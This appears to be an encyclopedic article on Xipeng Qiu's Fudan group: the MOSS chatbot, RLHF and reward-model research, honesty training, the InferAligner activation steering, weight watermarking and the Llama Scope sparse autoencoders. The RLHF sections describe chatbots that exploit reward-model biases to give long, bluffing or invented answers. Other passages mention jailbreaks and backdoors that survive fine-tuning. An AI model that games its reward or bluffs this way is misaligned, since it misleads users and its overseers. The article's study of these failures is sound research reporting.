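# Xipeng Qiu: open language models and sparse-autoencoder interpretability

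## Xipeng Qiu, the MOSS chatbot and his public views on open models

Xipeng Qiu (邱锡鹏) is a professor of computer science at Fudan University in Shanghai. He works on natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language. He leads OpenMOSS, a research group that grew out of Fudan's natural language processing laboratory and now works with the Shanghai Innovation Institute. The group put the chatbot MOSS online in February 2023, less than three months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. In 2024 it published Llama Scope, a collection of tools for studying the internal workings of a language model.

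More than 100 universities in China teach from Qiu's textbook *Neural Networks and Deep Learning*, according to *独家｜复旦邱锡鹏终于出山，又融10个亿*, a 2026 article from the investment news outlet ChinaVenture (投中网) carried by NetEase. In 2020 Qiu and five co-authors published *Pre-trained Models for Natural Language Processing*, a survey of the family of models that now includes ChatGPT. He took a degree outside computing, moved to computer vision, and turned to language after his doctorate.

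Qiu's students did much of the work published under his name. Tianxiang Sun, then a doctoral student, was the main developer of MOSS and first author of its paper. Zhengfu He, the third author, later led the group's interpretability research. Qinyuan Cheng also worked on MOSS and later studied whether an assistant can tell what it does not know. Shimin Li became chief executive of MOSI, the company Qiu founded.

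A language model is a program that predicts the next token in a text. A token may be a word, part of a word or a Chinese character. (The same article on NetEase credits Qiu with the Chinese term for "token", 词元.) The program makes each prediction by running the tokens through many layers of arithmetic. The fixed numbers in that arithmetic are the model's weights, and MOSS has 16 billion of them. Activations are the temporary numbers that the layers compute for each token, so they change with every text.

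Developers set a model's weights in two rounds. In pre-training they train the model to predict a huge amount of text, and in fine-tuning they repeat this on a much smaller set of chosen examples, such as polite and useful conversations. A model has open weights if its developer publishes them for download, so that anyone can run the model on their own machine, fine-tune it again or inspect its activations. ChatGPT users, by contrast, send text to OpenAI and see only the reply.

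### How the team built MOSS

In an interview for Fudan University's *复旦团队发布MOSS模型，研究成果将开源* (2023), Qiu said preparations for MOSS began in 2021, when the laboratory started publishing Chinese language models. It turned to large models in 2022, then spent about half a year getting them to follow instructions and hold a conversation. OpenAI had not published how it built ChatGPT, so the team worked from the little information that was public.

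The first version, OpenChat 001, was an internal trial in January 2023. According to Sun's account, relayed in EEPW's *复旦开源首个「中国版ChatGPT」MOSS!全新插件系统,能上网,会鸡兔同笼(2)* (2023), the team lacked computing power but could at least try to make data. It took user requests from the appendix of an OpenAI paper and had an OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, expand them into about 400,000 dialogues. It then used these dialogues to fine-tune CodeGen, an existing open model with 16 billion weights built for writing computer code.

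On 19 January Sun typed a question in Chinese and got a correct answer in English. Lin (2023), in *Professor*, put the Chinese share of the training data at that point below 0.1%. Qiu told the university's newspaper that he was too excited to sleep that night. The team later hypothesized from this episode that knowledge can pass between two languages without matched pairs of sentences. Sun, Zhang and colleagues report in *MOSS* (2024) that their base model could state in Chinese things that its training text contained only in English. They call this preliminary and give no measurements.

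For MOSS 002, the team added about 30 billion tokens of Chinese text and a larger set of dialogues meant to make the model helpful, honest and harmless. Team members wrote 188 example requests by hand. OpenAI's text-davinci-003 used these to generate more than a million new requests, then wrote both sides of the conversations. Honesty mainly meant that the assistant should give its own name and developer correctly. Harmlessness training needed aggressive requests, such as how to rob a bank, but it was hard to get text-davinci-003 to generate them. The team therefore used 38,873 requests that people had written for the AI company Anthropic to provoke a chatbot into bad answers. These were all in English, and the Chinese part of the dataset had no harmlessness requests.

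The public test opened on 20 February 2023, and demand overwhelmed the server the same day. Qian (2023), in *Fudan University Releases China's First ChatGPT-Like Bot for Public Testing*, reported that many users got only a notice asking them to try again the next day. The team also used the test to collect data, receiving about 100,000 requests, of which 53% were open questions and 13.5% concerned code. Because this mix differed from the one in OpenAI's paper, the team picked about 10,000 of the requests as new examples and repeated the procedure, this time using OpenAI's newer gpt-3.5-turbo to write the dialogues.

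Qiu's team trained MOSS 003 on roughly 1.1 million conversations and released it in April 2023. About 75,000 of the conversations dealt with harmlessness and about 5,000 with honesty.

The team gives two accounts of MOSS's pre-training. Sun and colleagues describe a corpus of 677 billion tokens (57% English text, 28% code and 15% Chinese) and two months of training on 128 Nvidia A100 chips. According to OpenMOSS's model card for *moss-moon-003-sft*, the model began as CodeGen and was trained on a further 100 billion Chinese and 20 billion English tokens, for a total of 700 billion. The two accounts fit together if the 677 billion tokens include those CodeGen had already been trained on, which seems the most likely explanation. The team's own addition would then be mostly Chinese text.

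Sun also responded to rumours that MOSS was a distilled ChatGPT, meaning a model trained to imitate ChatGPT's output. He replied that gpt-3.5-turbo had not yet been released when MOSS 002 finished training. That is true, but text-davinci-003 generated the dialogues for the first two versions and gpt-3.5-turbo generated those for the third, so every version of MOSS learned its conversational style from OpenAI's models. The paper says openly that a university laboratory could not pay people to write a million dialogues.

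The same shortage shaped the last stage of training. OpenAI had used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF): people compare answers, a reward model learns to score answers as those people would, and further training pushes the chatbot towards high scores. The Fudan team replaced the people with GPT-4. It took 113,000 conversations, collected six different models' versions of the final reply to each, and had GPT-4 pick the better reply in all 15 possible pairs. The reward model then learned by minimising

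loss = −log σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) )

averaged over the pairs. Here x is the conversation so far, y_w the reply that GPT-4 preferred, y_l the other reply and r the score; σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss shrinks as the preferred reply's score pulls ahead.

Instead of using reinforcement learning, the team then scored 100,000 of its own training conversations, sorted them into six grades from 0 to 100, and wrote the grade in front of each reply before fine-tuning again. In use, the software always inserts the grade 100, and the model continues with the kind of text that followed that grade in training. In the team's comparison, this worked about as well as reinforcement learning and took less computing. The reward model agreed with GPT-4 on 96.6% of held-out pairs, but Sun and colleagues attributed this to the wide gaps in quality between the six models. Telling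 a very weak model's reply from a strong one's is easy, and it is much less clear that the scores could separate two decent answers.

MOSS 003 could also use a search engine, a calculator, an equation solver and an image generator, which the team called plugins. About 300,000 extra dialogues trained it when to call them, and a line at the top of each conversation listed which were switched on. When the relevant tool was on, the model called the search engine in 99.3% of the test cases that needed it, but the equation solver in only 52.3%. When the calculator was off, the model still tried to call it 28.7% of the time. The team saw no problem in this because the surrounding software can ignore a forbidden call. That is reasonable for a calculator, but it means the switch relied on the software because training didn't reliably stop the model from making forbidden calls.

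The April release consisted of the base model and two fine-tuned versions, one of them with plugins. Most of the data and the versions with the graded training were to follow. At first OpenLMLab, the name under which the team published its files, offered only a small portion of the plugin dialogues. Running the model took about 30 gigabytes of graphics memory, so it needed a single A100 or two consumer cards. Commercial use was free but required a signed form. Under the terms in Fudan University's repository, anyone who runs a service on MOSS is responsible for any misleading or harmful output.

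On 1,200 real user requests, the fine-tuned MOSS model beat gpt-3.5-turbo 27% of the time, lost 41% of the time and tied on the rest. It beat Chinese Alpaca, another open model of the time, on 68%. The team admitted that its scores on academic knowledge tests were not competitive, and warned users at release that MOSS could still produce factual errors, biased statements and harmful content. Sun had been blunter in March, saying in SHINE's *Fudan's ChatGPT-like chatbot 'achieves fundamental functions'* (2023) that the answers varied a great deal, especially in Chinese, and that the next version should "raise the lower limit".

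Chinese newspapers usually call MOSS the country's first ChatGPT-like model. Qian used the phrase the day after the launch, and ChinaVenture still uses it in its article on NetEase. The paper makes a more modest claim, calling MOSS "one of the pioneer" models, though its timeline puts MOSS about three weeks ahead of Zhipu's ChatGLM and Baidu's Ernie Bot. Chinese open models have since gone from catching up to leading. In Huxiu's *美国AI研究员Nathan Lambert中国行* (2026), Lambert, an American who has helped build open models, says the strongest ones in the world now come from Moonshot and Zhipu.

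### Cheaper adaptation, speech and images

A university could build MOSS because the team started from someone else's base model. Adapting a large model is still expensive, and the group has worked on reducing that cost before and after MOSS.

Sun led the 2022 work on black-box tuning, with Qiu as last author. The method suits a model that a company offers only as an online service. The user's program puts a short string of adjustable numbers in front of the text, checks how good the model's output is, and improves the numbers by trial and error. The model's weights never change, and the program doesn't have to calculate how to change them, which is the most computationally demanding part of ordinary fine-tuning.

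LOMO, from June 2023, is for people who have a model's weights. Ordinary fine-tuning computes a correction for every weight and keeps all the corrections in memory until it applies them. LOMO applies each correction as soon as it computes it, then discards it. Xu (2023), in *发挥上海自身优势，建设国际算法创新基地*, reports that this cuts the memory needed for training to 10.8% of the earlier level. One machine with consumer graphics cards can then fine-tune all 65 billion weights of a model.

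SpeechGPT (2023) and AnyGPT (2024) extended the group's work beyond text. Both turn other signals into tokens. A separate network, the encoder, reduces a recording or picture to a sequence of small pieces and replaces each with the closest entry in a fixed, numbered list. These entries are added to the model's vocabulary, and the model predicts them as it predicts words. Another network then turns its predictions back into sound or images. SpeechGPT used this method for spoken conversation, and AnyGPT combined text, speech and images in one system, as Shanghai Observer's *模思智能完成超10亿元Pre-A轮融资，创始人邱锡鹏给出下一代AI新思考* (2026) recounts. Qiu says his group was the first to have a language model process speech directly, a year before OpenAI's GPT-4o.

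### What Qiu has said in public

Qiu made his boldest forecast in early March 2023, within two weeks of the launch. He said MOSS was to be a base for artificial general intelligence, meaning machines that solve problems as well as people do, and Lin quotes him as saying this "will become a reality in maybe five to 10 years". He compared MOSS to a clever child that cannot yet do much but learns quickly. His evidence was mostly a surprising result from January, when a model trained on almost no Chinese coped with a Chinese question. This was a real finding about how such models generalise, but it gives little support for a date.

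In the interview with Fudan University, Qiu said he built MOSS to show that China was not far behind and that big companies need not have a monopoly on the technology. ChatGPT was not available in mainland China, and he did not expect foreign developers to put Chinese first. He said his laboratory would try to remain a research body "not driven by profit", sharing its results free with academics and opening them to industry "within the law". He also expected the work to get harder, because giving the model values would require outside specialists.

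In April, Qiu made an economic argument for openness. At a forum at Fudan's School of Management, he called open source a possible "China path" for generative AI, according to Shanghai Daily's *Fudan's ChatGPT-like bot MOSS to be open source in mid-April* (2023). He argued that OpenAI had Microsoft's money and plenty of data, while Chinese firms had less of both and didn't share their data, so many of them were duplicating low-value work. With a shared open model, each firm could concentrate on its own field, such as medicine or education. He added that MOSS would be "in line" with ethics and humane values. That remark, like the one about specialists, concerns how MOSS itself should behave, not what other people might do with the weights after downloading and altering them.

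By July 2023 the duplication was obvious. Xu cites a count of 79 Chinese models with at least a billion parameters by the end of May. Qiu told Xu that their base models were rather alike in technique, design and ability, and that none had really impressed him. His own priority had become lowering costs. Tuning a model of MOSS's class took a machine worth more than a million yuan, which ordinary research institutes could not afford, and his group developed LOMO to address this. He also argued for Chinese technology at every level, running on Chinese hardware, so that nobody could cut off the supply. This case for openness differs from the one about monopoly in March, because a country can want a self-sufficient industry without caring much whether the weights are public.

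Three years later he sounded more cautious about forecasts. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, he said that technology was very difficult to predict and that present models still understood the world far too poorly, according to The Paper's *邱锡鹏：下一代AI缺的不是更多模态，而是理解情境* (2026). A model may recognise the words "it's all right" but miss that the speaker is hiding disappointment. In the same remarks he suggested that AI may design the next generation of AI. He presented this as a direction to explore, starting from today's coding models and agents, and gave no date.

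In the October 2026 ChinaVenture interview that NetEase republished, Qiu explained why he had not started a company in 2023, when nearly all the leading investors came to see him. Some of them wanted a "Chinese OpenAI", which he thought would take more than copying the American one. He also thought that models were not ready to become an industry and that the future did not lie with models that only produce text. Early funding, he said, would have pushed his team into a commercial pace before it had thought those problems through. When the interviewer pointed out that two professors of his generation had started companies that were now listed or close to it, he replied that AI is a very long contest and that opportunities come every year.

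Qiu has an interest in this account because he is founder and chief scientist of MOSI, which came out of his group in late 2024 and builds models for live speech and video. Zhidongxi's *10亿！上海大模型创企拿下新融资* (2026) reports that MOSI announced more than 1 billion yuan in new funding that October. The interview appeared on the day of the announcement.

The record partly supports Qiu. SpeechGPT appeared in 2023, so the turn away from pure text did happen early. But in March of that year his plans were more conventional. He wanted better Chinese data, more conversations with users, and a MOSS with 50 or 100 billion weights, which is roughly what the companies that did take the money later built.

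## How the group tried to make models honest and harmless

The MOSS team had not used reinforcement learning. In July 2023, three months after MOSS was released, a larger team from the same laboratory took up this harder method. In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I*, Zheng, Dou and colleagues (2023) tried to work out why reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) fails so often, and published code for a more stable version.

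Qiu's role in the group's alignment work varies by paper. He is one of 27 authors on each of the two *Secrets of RLHF* reports, and he is not listed as a contact on either. He is a corresponding author, one of the people responsible for the work, on the studies of honesty, steering and watermarking described below, but someone else at Fudan led each one.

### Why training against a reward model goes wrong

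The first two of RLHF's three steps resemble what the MOSS team did. Developers fine-tune a model on example dialogues, then train a reward model on pairs of answers compared by people instead of GPT-4. The reward model is a language model whose last layer outputs one number instead of a prediction of the next token. Its loss for each pair is again −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected).

If the reward model gives the chosen answer 2.0 and the rejected one 0.5, the gap is 1.5, σ(1.5) is about 0.82, and the loss is about 0.20. If the scores are reversed, σ(−1.5) is about 0.18 and the loss is about 1.70. Training changes the model most on pairs it ranks against the label, which helps when the label is right but teaches the model a mistake when the annotator picked the worse answer.

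In the third step the chatbot writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) makes the tokens of high-scoring answers more likely. PPO moves in small steps. It divides each token's new probability by its old one, and once that ratio leaves a narrow band, say 0.8 to 1.2, pushing further in the same direction earns nothing. A separate penalty limits the drift over the whole run:

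total reward = r(x, y) − η · KL

KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence measures how far the chatbot's token probabilities have moved from those of the fine-tuned model it started as. The number η sets how strongly the chatbot is penalized for this change. The procedure keeps four models in memory: the chatbot, a frozen copy of its starting point, the reward model, and a "critic" that estimates the expected score.

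When the team ran plain PPO on a chatbot with 7 billion weights, the reward climbed and the training loss settled, but neither people nor GPT-4 rated the answers as better. The chatbot had fallen into a few patterns that the reward model scored too highly, a failure the team calls pattern collapse.

Some of the reward models' errors suggest where such patterns come from. The team examined the test pairs on which the models' scores differed most from human judgments. The Chinese reward model gave higher scores to much longer answers, even ones with invented facts. When the question was who the gymnast Zou Kai was, it scored a false biography well above a short, correct one. The English reward model gave lower scores to answers that acknowledged missing information. A chatbot trained hard to maximize either model's scores would learn to bluff, so the problem concerns honesty as much as stability.

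Because the reward could not reveal the collapse, Zheng and colleagues looked for other signs and found three: answers grow longer, KL rises sharply, and perplexity (a measure of how unsure the chatbot is about its next token) falls. All three take little compute to track during training.

PPO-max, the version they published, combines known techniques. It rescales rewards by their running average and spread, cuts off extreme values, and applies the KL penalty at every token. It also trains the critic for a while before the chatbot starts to change, and mixes in ordinary pre-training text to preserve the chatbot's general language ability. The KL penalty was critical. Anthropic had used a weight of 0.001 and seen little effect, while the Fudan team used 0.05. With PPO-max, training stayed stable for 10,000 steps.

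RLHF's clearest gain was in harmlessness. On English prompts meant to provoke harmful answers, annotators preferred the RLHF model 62% of the time and the model that was only fine-tuned 5% of the time. On ordinary requests for help, the figures were 44% and 30%. The team also compared its models with ChatGPT on harmful prompts, with GPT-4 as judge. RLHF cut the share of comparisons the models lost from 45% to 24% in English and from 37% to 29% in Chinese. The report's introduction calls this "comparable" to ChatGPT, but its results section says the models still lag behind.

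Unlike MOSS 002, the new models had harmlessness data in Chinese. Professional annotators labelled 39,000 Chinese pairs for the new reward model, 8,000 of them about harmlessness. The team still thought this too little for a full evaluation. It also said it had aimed more for stable training than for the best final model, and had found no score it could use during training to predict the outcome.

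*A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) credits PPO-max with making training more stable. PPO dominated the early large RLHF systems and remains an important baseline, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), though it takes a lot of computation because the chatbot must keep writing new answers to learn from. Models still exploit patterns that reward models overrate, a problem researchers now usually call reward hacking. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) proposes a new way to detect and reduce it in models trained with PPO.

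### When the human labels are wrong

If the reward model limits what RLHF can achieve, the data it learns from matters. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) starts from the fact that people often disagree about which answer is better. Anthropic's researchers agreed with their crowd workers on only about 63% of pairs, and OpenAI's labellers agreed with each other on about 73%.

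To find doubtful labels, the team trained ten reward models on the same Anthropic data in different random orders. For each pair of answers, it subtracted the rejected answer's score from the chosen answer's score in each model, and called the average difference the preference strength. In one pair, the user had asked for a singer's home address, and the annotator preferred a refusal to an answer that gave it. That pair had a strength of 9.16. Another pair, with two nearly identical questions about a running routine, had a strength of 0.0027. About a quarter of all pairs had a negative strength, meaning that the models on average scored the rejected answer higher than the one the annotator had chosen.

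GPT-4's labels mostly agreed with this vote. They matched the human labels in 95.6% of the 500 validation pairs with the highest scores, 54.4% of those with scores near zero, and only 16.4% of the 500 with the lowest scores. The team then trained new reward models on separate slices of the data. Models trained on the lowest-scoring fifth performed worse than chance, and those trained on the next fifth performed at about chance level.

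The remedy depends on the kind of label. For pairs that are probably wrong, the team swapped the chosen and rejected answers, and the reward model then learned something useful from them. For ambiguous pairs it used label smoothing, which treats a label as probably right instead of certainly right:

loss = −(1 − α) log p − α log(1 − p)

Here p is the probability the reward model gives to the human's choice, and α is the allowance for error. With α at 0.1, the loss is lowest when p is 0.9, which corresponds to a score gap of about 2.2. A wider gap raises the loss again, which discourages overconfidence. Smoothing also helped on the pairs with the strongest preferences, where the reward model otherwise picked up superficial patterns. Another change to the loss encourages wider score gaps where the preference is stronger.

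The cleaned-up reward models made PPO more stable. Even without the KL penalty, the chatbot drifted from its starting point at a steady rate, whereas with ordinary reward models it shifted erratically late in training. GPT-4 judged the resulting chatbots clearly better on harmful prompts but only somewhat better on helpful ones. Wang's team suggests that the harmlessness data may have contained more bad labels, or that helpfulness and harmlessness conflict.

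All ten reward models learn from the same annotators, so their vote can expose isolated labelling mistakes but not a preference that most annotators share. If most annotators reward long, confident answers, all ten models will score such answers highly. GPT-4 is only a partial check, since it both relabelled the validation data and judged the final chatbots.

The second half of the report deals with another weakness. As the chatbot changes, its answers become unlike those the reward model has seen, and the reward scores no longer distinguish between the new answers. The team's method, MetaRM, adjusts the reward model to separate these answers while still learning from the old human comparisons. Wang and colleagues say this allowed three to four rounds of steady improvement without new labels.

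### Teaching an assistant to say "I don't know"

Training with a reward model that penalizes admissions of ignorance is a poor way to teach honesty. MOSS's honesty training had mostly taught the model to give its correct name and developer. *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheng, Sun and colleagues, 2024) addressed the harder problem of getting an assistant to decline questions it would answer wrongly.

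The group worked with Llama-2-7b-chat, a small open chatbot from Meta, and about 88,000 trivia questions. The model answered each question ten times. If all ten answers were right, the question counted as known, and one of those answers became the training target. Otherwise the target was a fixed sentence saying that the question was beyond the model's knowledge. The dataset is specific to that model, because another model would answer different questions correctly.

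Each reply falls into one of four quadrants. A correct answer is a "known known", and a refusal of a question the model cannot answer is a "known unknown". The study counts both as truthful. A refusal of a question the model can answer is an "unknown known", and a wrong answer is an "unknown unknown".

The study compared a simple instruction to admit ignorance with five kinds of training. Fine-tuning teaches the model to copy target replies. Direct preference optimization (DPO) learns from pairs of better and worse replies without a separate reward model. PPO uses a reward model, and best-of-ten uses one to choose among ten replies. Relabelling puts a confidence level in front of each question, much as the MOSS team put a grade in front of each reply. The table gives percentages of test questions. Its last row shows the results for a model that refuses every question, calculated from the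 dataset's labels.

| Method | Correct answers, trivia | Correct refusals, trivia | Truthful, trivia | Truthful, Google queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction only | 37.4 | 29.6 | 66.9 | 61.5 |
| Fine-tuning | 28.6 | 46.2 | 74.8 | 69.9 |
| DPO | 39.3 | 38.6 | 77.9 | 66.5 |
| PPO | 35.9 | 40.6 | 76.5 | 65.2 |
| Best-of-ten | 38.4 | 40.6 | 79.0 | 68.0 |
| Relabelling | 27.4 | 48.6 | 75.9 | 72.3 |
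| Refusing everything | 0 | 55.0 | 55.0 | 75.4 |

After fine-tuning, the model gave wrong answers to only 6% of the trivia questions, but needless refusals rose to 19.2%. Since the model knew 45% of the answers, it refused more than two in five of the questions it could have answered. DPO and best-of-ten recovered most of the lost answers. Fine-tuning the larger Llama-2-70b-chat in the same way reduced needless refusals to 10.8%. Training the small model on a dataset built for a different model, Baichuan2, raised them to 36.4%, which supports the idea that the data has to fit the model.

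The trivia results are a real improvement. The results on Google queries, which the models had not seen in training, are less convincing, because a model that refused every question would have scored higher than all six methods. This is partly due to a strict rule under which a model that answers a question correctly nine times out of ten still counts as not knowing the answer. The score treats a correct answer and a justified refusal as equally good, though most users would not.

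*Loki's Dance of Illusions* (2025), a survey of false statements by language models, reports that models trained with RLHF still often try to answer questions beyond their knowledge.

Three months earlier the group had measured the problem in Chinese. *Evaluating Hallucinations in Chinese Large Language Models* (Cheng, Sun and colleagues, 2023) introduced HalluQA, a set of 450 questions that existing models tended to get wrong. Of these, 206 test knowledge and 244 contain a trap, such as asking what kind of tree grows on the moon, where Chinese legend puts an osmanthus. Of 24 models, 18 gave sound answers less than half the time. Baidu's Ernie Bot, which can search the web, came first with 69.3%, and GPT-4 scored 53.1%. HalluQA counts a refusal as a failure unless the question has no answer, so an assistant that had learned to say "I don't know" would often lose points. The test is much smaller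 than the one in *C-FAITH* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which used software to generate 60,702 Chinese entries from 1,399 documents.

### Borrowing a safe model's refusals

Companies often fine-tune an open base model for finance or medicine, and the result may have no safety training. *InferAligner* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) addresses this without further training by changing the model's activations while it runs.

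The method first needs a direction that separates harmful from harmless requests. The researchers feed a model 64 requests of each kind, record the activations at the last token, and subtract the harmless average from the harmful one. They do this twice. The direction from the unprotected model serves as a detector, and the one from a safety-trained relative, here Llama-2's chat version, serves as the correction. When the detector finds that a request looks harmful, the software changes the activations in the middle layers:

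new activation = old activation + α · (safe model's direction)

The strength α was 4 for most models. The software changes nothing when the request looks harmless. The group's later sparse autoencoders are based on a similar idea, that a direction in a model's activations can represent something recognisable.

The method cut the share of harmful requests that a finance model answered from 38.4% to 0%, and the share of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's safeguards, from 48.2% to 0.2%. The medical and mathematical models' rates fell to zero on both measures, and accuracy in all three fields stayed the same. Adding 100 safe examples to the fine-tuning data also stopped nearly all the direct requests, but about 14% of jailbreaks still worked on the finance and mathematics models. The method also worked on LLaVA, a model that reads images as well as text.

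These near-perfect scores come from a fairly narrow test. The harmful requests used to define the directions came from the same collection as those in the test, and the jailbreaks were 50 of the same requests, each disguised in ten ways. The accuracy tests contained only plainly innocent questions, so they did not measure how often the method would refuse a harmless question that sounds dangerous. The method also needed the safe model's direction, because correcting the unprotected model with its own direction did not produce clear refusals.

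InferAligner has a more basic limit for open models. It is extra software that runs alongside the weights and leaves them unchanged, so anyone who has downloaded the weights can run them without it. A company that serves a model can keep InferAligner switched on to protect its customers, but InferAligner does little against someone who wants harmful answers.

### The security of published weights

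Qiu's group had studied attacks on language models well before MOSS. *BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) showed that small wording changes that preserve a text's meaning can make a language model misjudge it. *Backdoor Attacks on Pre-trained Models by Layerwise Weight Poisoning* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2021) showed that a published model can carry a backdoor that survives the user's fine-tuning.

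Publishers who release a model's weights also risk others using the model in breach of its licence. In *Watermarking LLMs with Weight Quantization*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2023) add a watermark that appears when the model runs at full precision but not when it is quantized. Quantization saves memory by rounding each weight to one of a few hundred levels. A weight that rounds to level 52 can move between about 51.6 and 52.4 and still round to 52. The researchers train the full-precision model to output an identifying message while keeping every weight within the range that rounds to the same level, so the quantized model works exactly as before.

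With GPT-Neo, an early open model, the message appeared every time. With the larger LLaMA, it appeared for 81% of test texts, or for all of them if one success in five tries was enough. But after more pre-training on other text, the message appeared only 2% of the time, or 15% if the mark was tied to a secret trigger phrase. Li and colleagues name this loss as the method's main weakness, though they point out that the extra training may damage the model. It's a serious weakness for open weights, since people download them largely to train them further.

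### Agents and reasoning models

*The Rise and Potential of Large Language Model Based Agents* (Xi, Chen and colleagues, 2023), which has 29 authors including Qiu, surveys programs that use a language model to perceive their surroundings, make decisions and act. It discusses a wider range of risks than the group's experiments, which focused on harmful answers. These risks include deliberate attacks, trustworthiness, misuse, unemployment and threats to the well-being of humanity.

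Qiu had a more central role in the second paper, as corresponding author. *Scaling of Search and Learning* (Zeng, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) describes how developers might reproduce o1, the OpenAI model that reasons at length before it answers. The roadmap has four parts. Developers start with a model that already reasons in useful ways, such as by breaking up a problem and correcting itself. They design rewards, ideally for single steps as well as for the final answer. The model then searches through many possible solutions, and it learns from what the search finds. The paper argues that a model trained only to imitate o1 cannot become much better than o1. MOSS had learned to converse through this kind of imitation. The paper also warns that more searching can make answers worse, because the reward model ends up scoring solutions unlike any it was trained on. The RLHF team had the same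 problem in 2023, when its chatbot's scores rose but its answers did not improve.

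## Llama Scope: sparse autoencoders for every layer of Llama-3.1-8B

InferAligner used one direction in a model's activations, and the researchers had to decide what it should represent before computing it. In October 2024, Qiu's group published *Llama Scope*, which presents 256 small networks that break down the activations of Llama-3.1-8B, an open Meta model with 8 billion weights. These networks provide a much larger set of directions, which nobody had chosen in advance. Zhengfu He is the paper's first author and Qiu its last.

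### Layers, features and superposition

For each token, Llama-3.1-8B keeps a running list of 4,096 numbers called the residual stream. At first the list depends only on the token itself. The model's 32 layers then update it in turn, each in two steps. The attention block brings in information from earlier tokens, for instance by linking "she" to a name in the previous sentence. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) block then processes each token separately. Both blocks add their output to the list and leave the rest of it in place:

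x′ = x + attention(x, earlier tokens)

x″ = x′ + MLP(x′)

After the last layer, the model converts the list into a probability for every possible next token.

The individual numbers in these lists are hard to interpret, as are many neurons, the units inside an MLP block. A well-known neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a model represents concepts as directions in activation space, called features, and stores more features than it has dimensions by letting them overlap.

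For example, a two-dimensional space can hold three features whose directions are 120 degrees apart. Activity along one direction then registers along each of the others at minus half its strength. This interference is large, but it does little harm if only one feature is active at a time. In 4,096 dimensions, two random directions typically overlap by only about 1/√4096, or 1.6%. A model could therefore hold many times more than 4,096 features, as long as few of them are active on any one token.

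### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that tries to recover these features. Its first half, the encoder, turns an activation x into a much longer list with one number per feature:

f(x) = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

W_enc and b_enc are learned numbers, and ReLU replaces every negative result with zero. The second half, the decoder, rebuilds the activation as a sum of feature directions d_1, d_2 and so on, each multiplied by how active that feature is:

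x̂ = b_dec + f_1 d_1 + f_2 d_2 + …

Training minimises

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ (f_1 + f_2 + …)

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is a sparsity penalty weighted by λ. Without the penalty, the network could use thousands of features for every activation, and the result would be no easier to read than the original numbers. The network learns its features without being given a list of concepts, so researchers work out what each feature stands for afterwards, mostly by reading the passages that activate it most strongly.

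As a side effect, the penalty pushes down every activation, including those that should be high. The Top-K design avoids this by dropping the penalty and instead keeping only the K largest activations for each token and setting the rest to zero. This guarantees sparsity, so training can focus on reconstruction.

### The suite and its three changes to Top-K

The group trained its networks at four sites in each layer: the residual stream, the output of the attention block, the output of the MLP block, and the step from the MLP's input to its output. Networks at that last site are called transcoders, and the group uses them for tracing computations. Each site has a narrow version with 8 times as many features as the model has dimensions (32,768) and a wide one with 32 times as many (131,072). The totals are

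32 layers × 4 sites × 2 widths = 256 networks

32 × 4 × (32,768 + 131,072) = 20,971,520 features

The number of distinct concepts is probably much smaller. Neighbouring layers share most of their residual stream, so the same concept will often turn up in several networks.

Ordinary Top-K ranks features by activation alone, but a feature's contribution to the reconstruction is its activation times the norm, or length, of its decoder direction. A feature with activation 3 and norm 0.5 contributes 1.5, while one with activation 2 and norm 1 contributes 2. Ranking by activation would keep the first and might drop the second, even though the second contributes more. *Llama Scope* ranks features by activation times norm instead. The reasoning is sound, but little measurement supports it, because the team suspected a bug in its own comparison of training with and without this change.

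A fixed K also makes every token use the same number of features, though a comma presumably needs fewer than a surname. After training, the team therefore replaced the ranking with a fixed threshold, which a feature's activation times its norm must exceed for the feature to count as active. With a threshold of 1.8, the feature that scores 2 stays and the one that scores 1.5 is dropped, regardless of the other features' scores. The number of active features can then vary from token to token.

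The team's remaining change was to start with a high K and lower it gradually over the first tenth of training. A feature that never ranks among the top K contributes nothing, so training doesn't adjust it, and it may stay dead permanently. A higher K at the start gives more features a chance to be adjusted early on.

### How well the features describe the model

The team compared its SAEs with an older type trained with a sparsity penalty. The new SAEs needed about 50 active features per token instead of about 150, with equal or better reconstruction, so people interpreting them have fewer features to read for each token.

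Low reconstruction error does not guarantee that people can interpret the features. The team judged a sample of features by the text that activated them and found about 10% uninterpretable. The rest had some recognisable theme, but a theme found in a feature's strongest activations may not describe its weaker ones well.

A stricter test replaces the model's own activations with the SAE's reconstruction and runs the remaining layers on it. At layer 15, this raised the model's prediction loss by 0.162, which means the probability it gave to the correct next token fell by about 15% on average (e^−0.162 ≈ 0.85). The part of the activation that the SAE misses evidently affects the model's predictions, and a researcher who reads only the features won't see it.

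The team trained the SAEs on the base model, but the SAEs also worked on the version that Meta fine-tuned to follow instructions. There the same replacement raised the loss by 0.090, a fall in probability of about 9%. This transfer is useful because people mostly talk to fine-tuned models, and training a new suite for each one would be expensive. However, reconstruction error was about 12% higher on long texts.

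The wider SAEs, which have four times as many features, can learn new concepts as well as split old features into finer ones, such as by replacing one feature for cars with several for different makes. The team cites a feature for Brexit, which a wider SAE learned and a narrower one had no equivalent for. The absence of a feature from an SAE is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks the concept, since a larger SAE might find it.

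The team also mapped which features lie close together and found a cluster related to threats to humanity. These features respond to topics in text, and a model needs something like them to predict the next word of a news report or a novel about a catastrophe. The cluster is therefore not evidence of what the model intends or would do.

### Gemma Scope, a reasoning model and outside users

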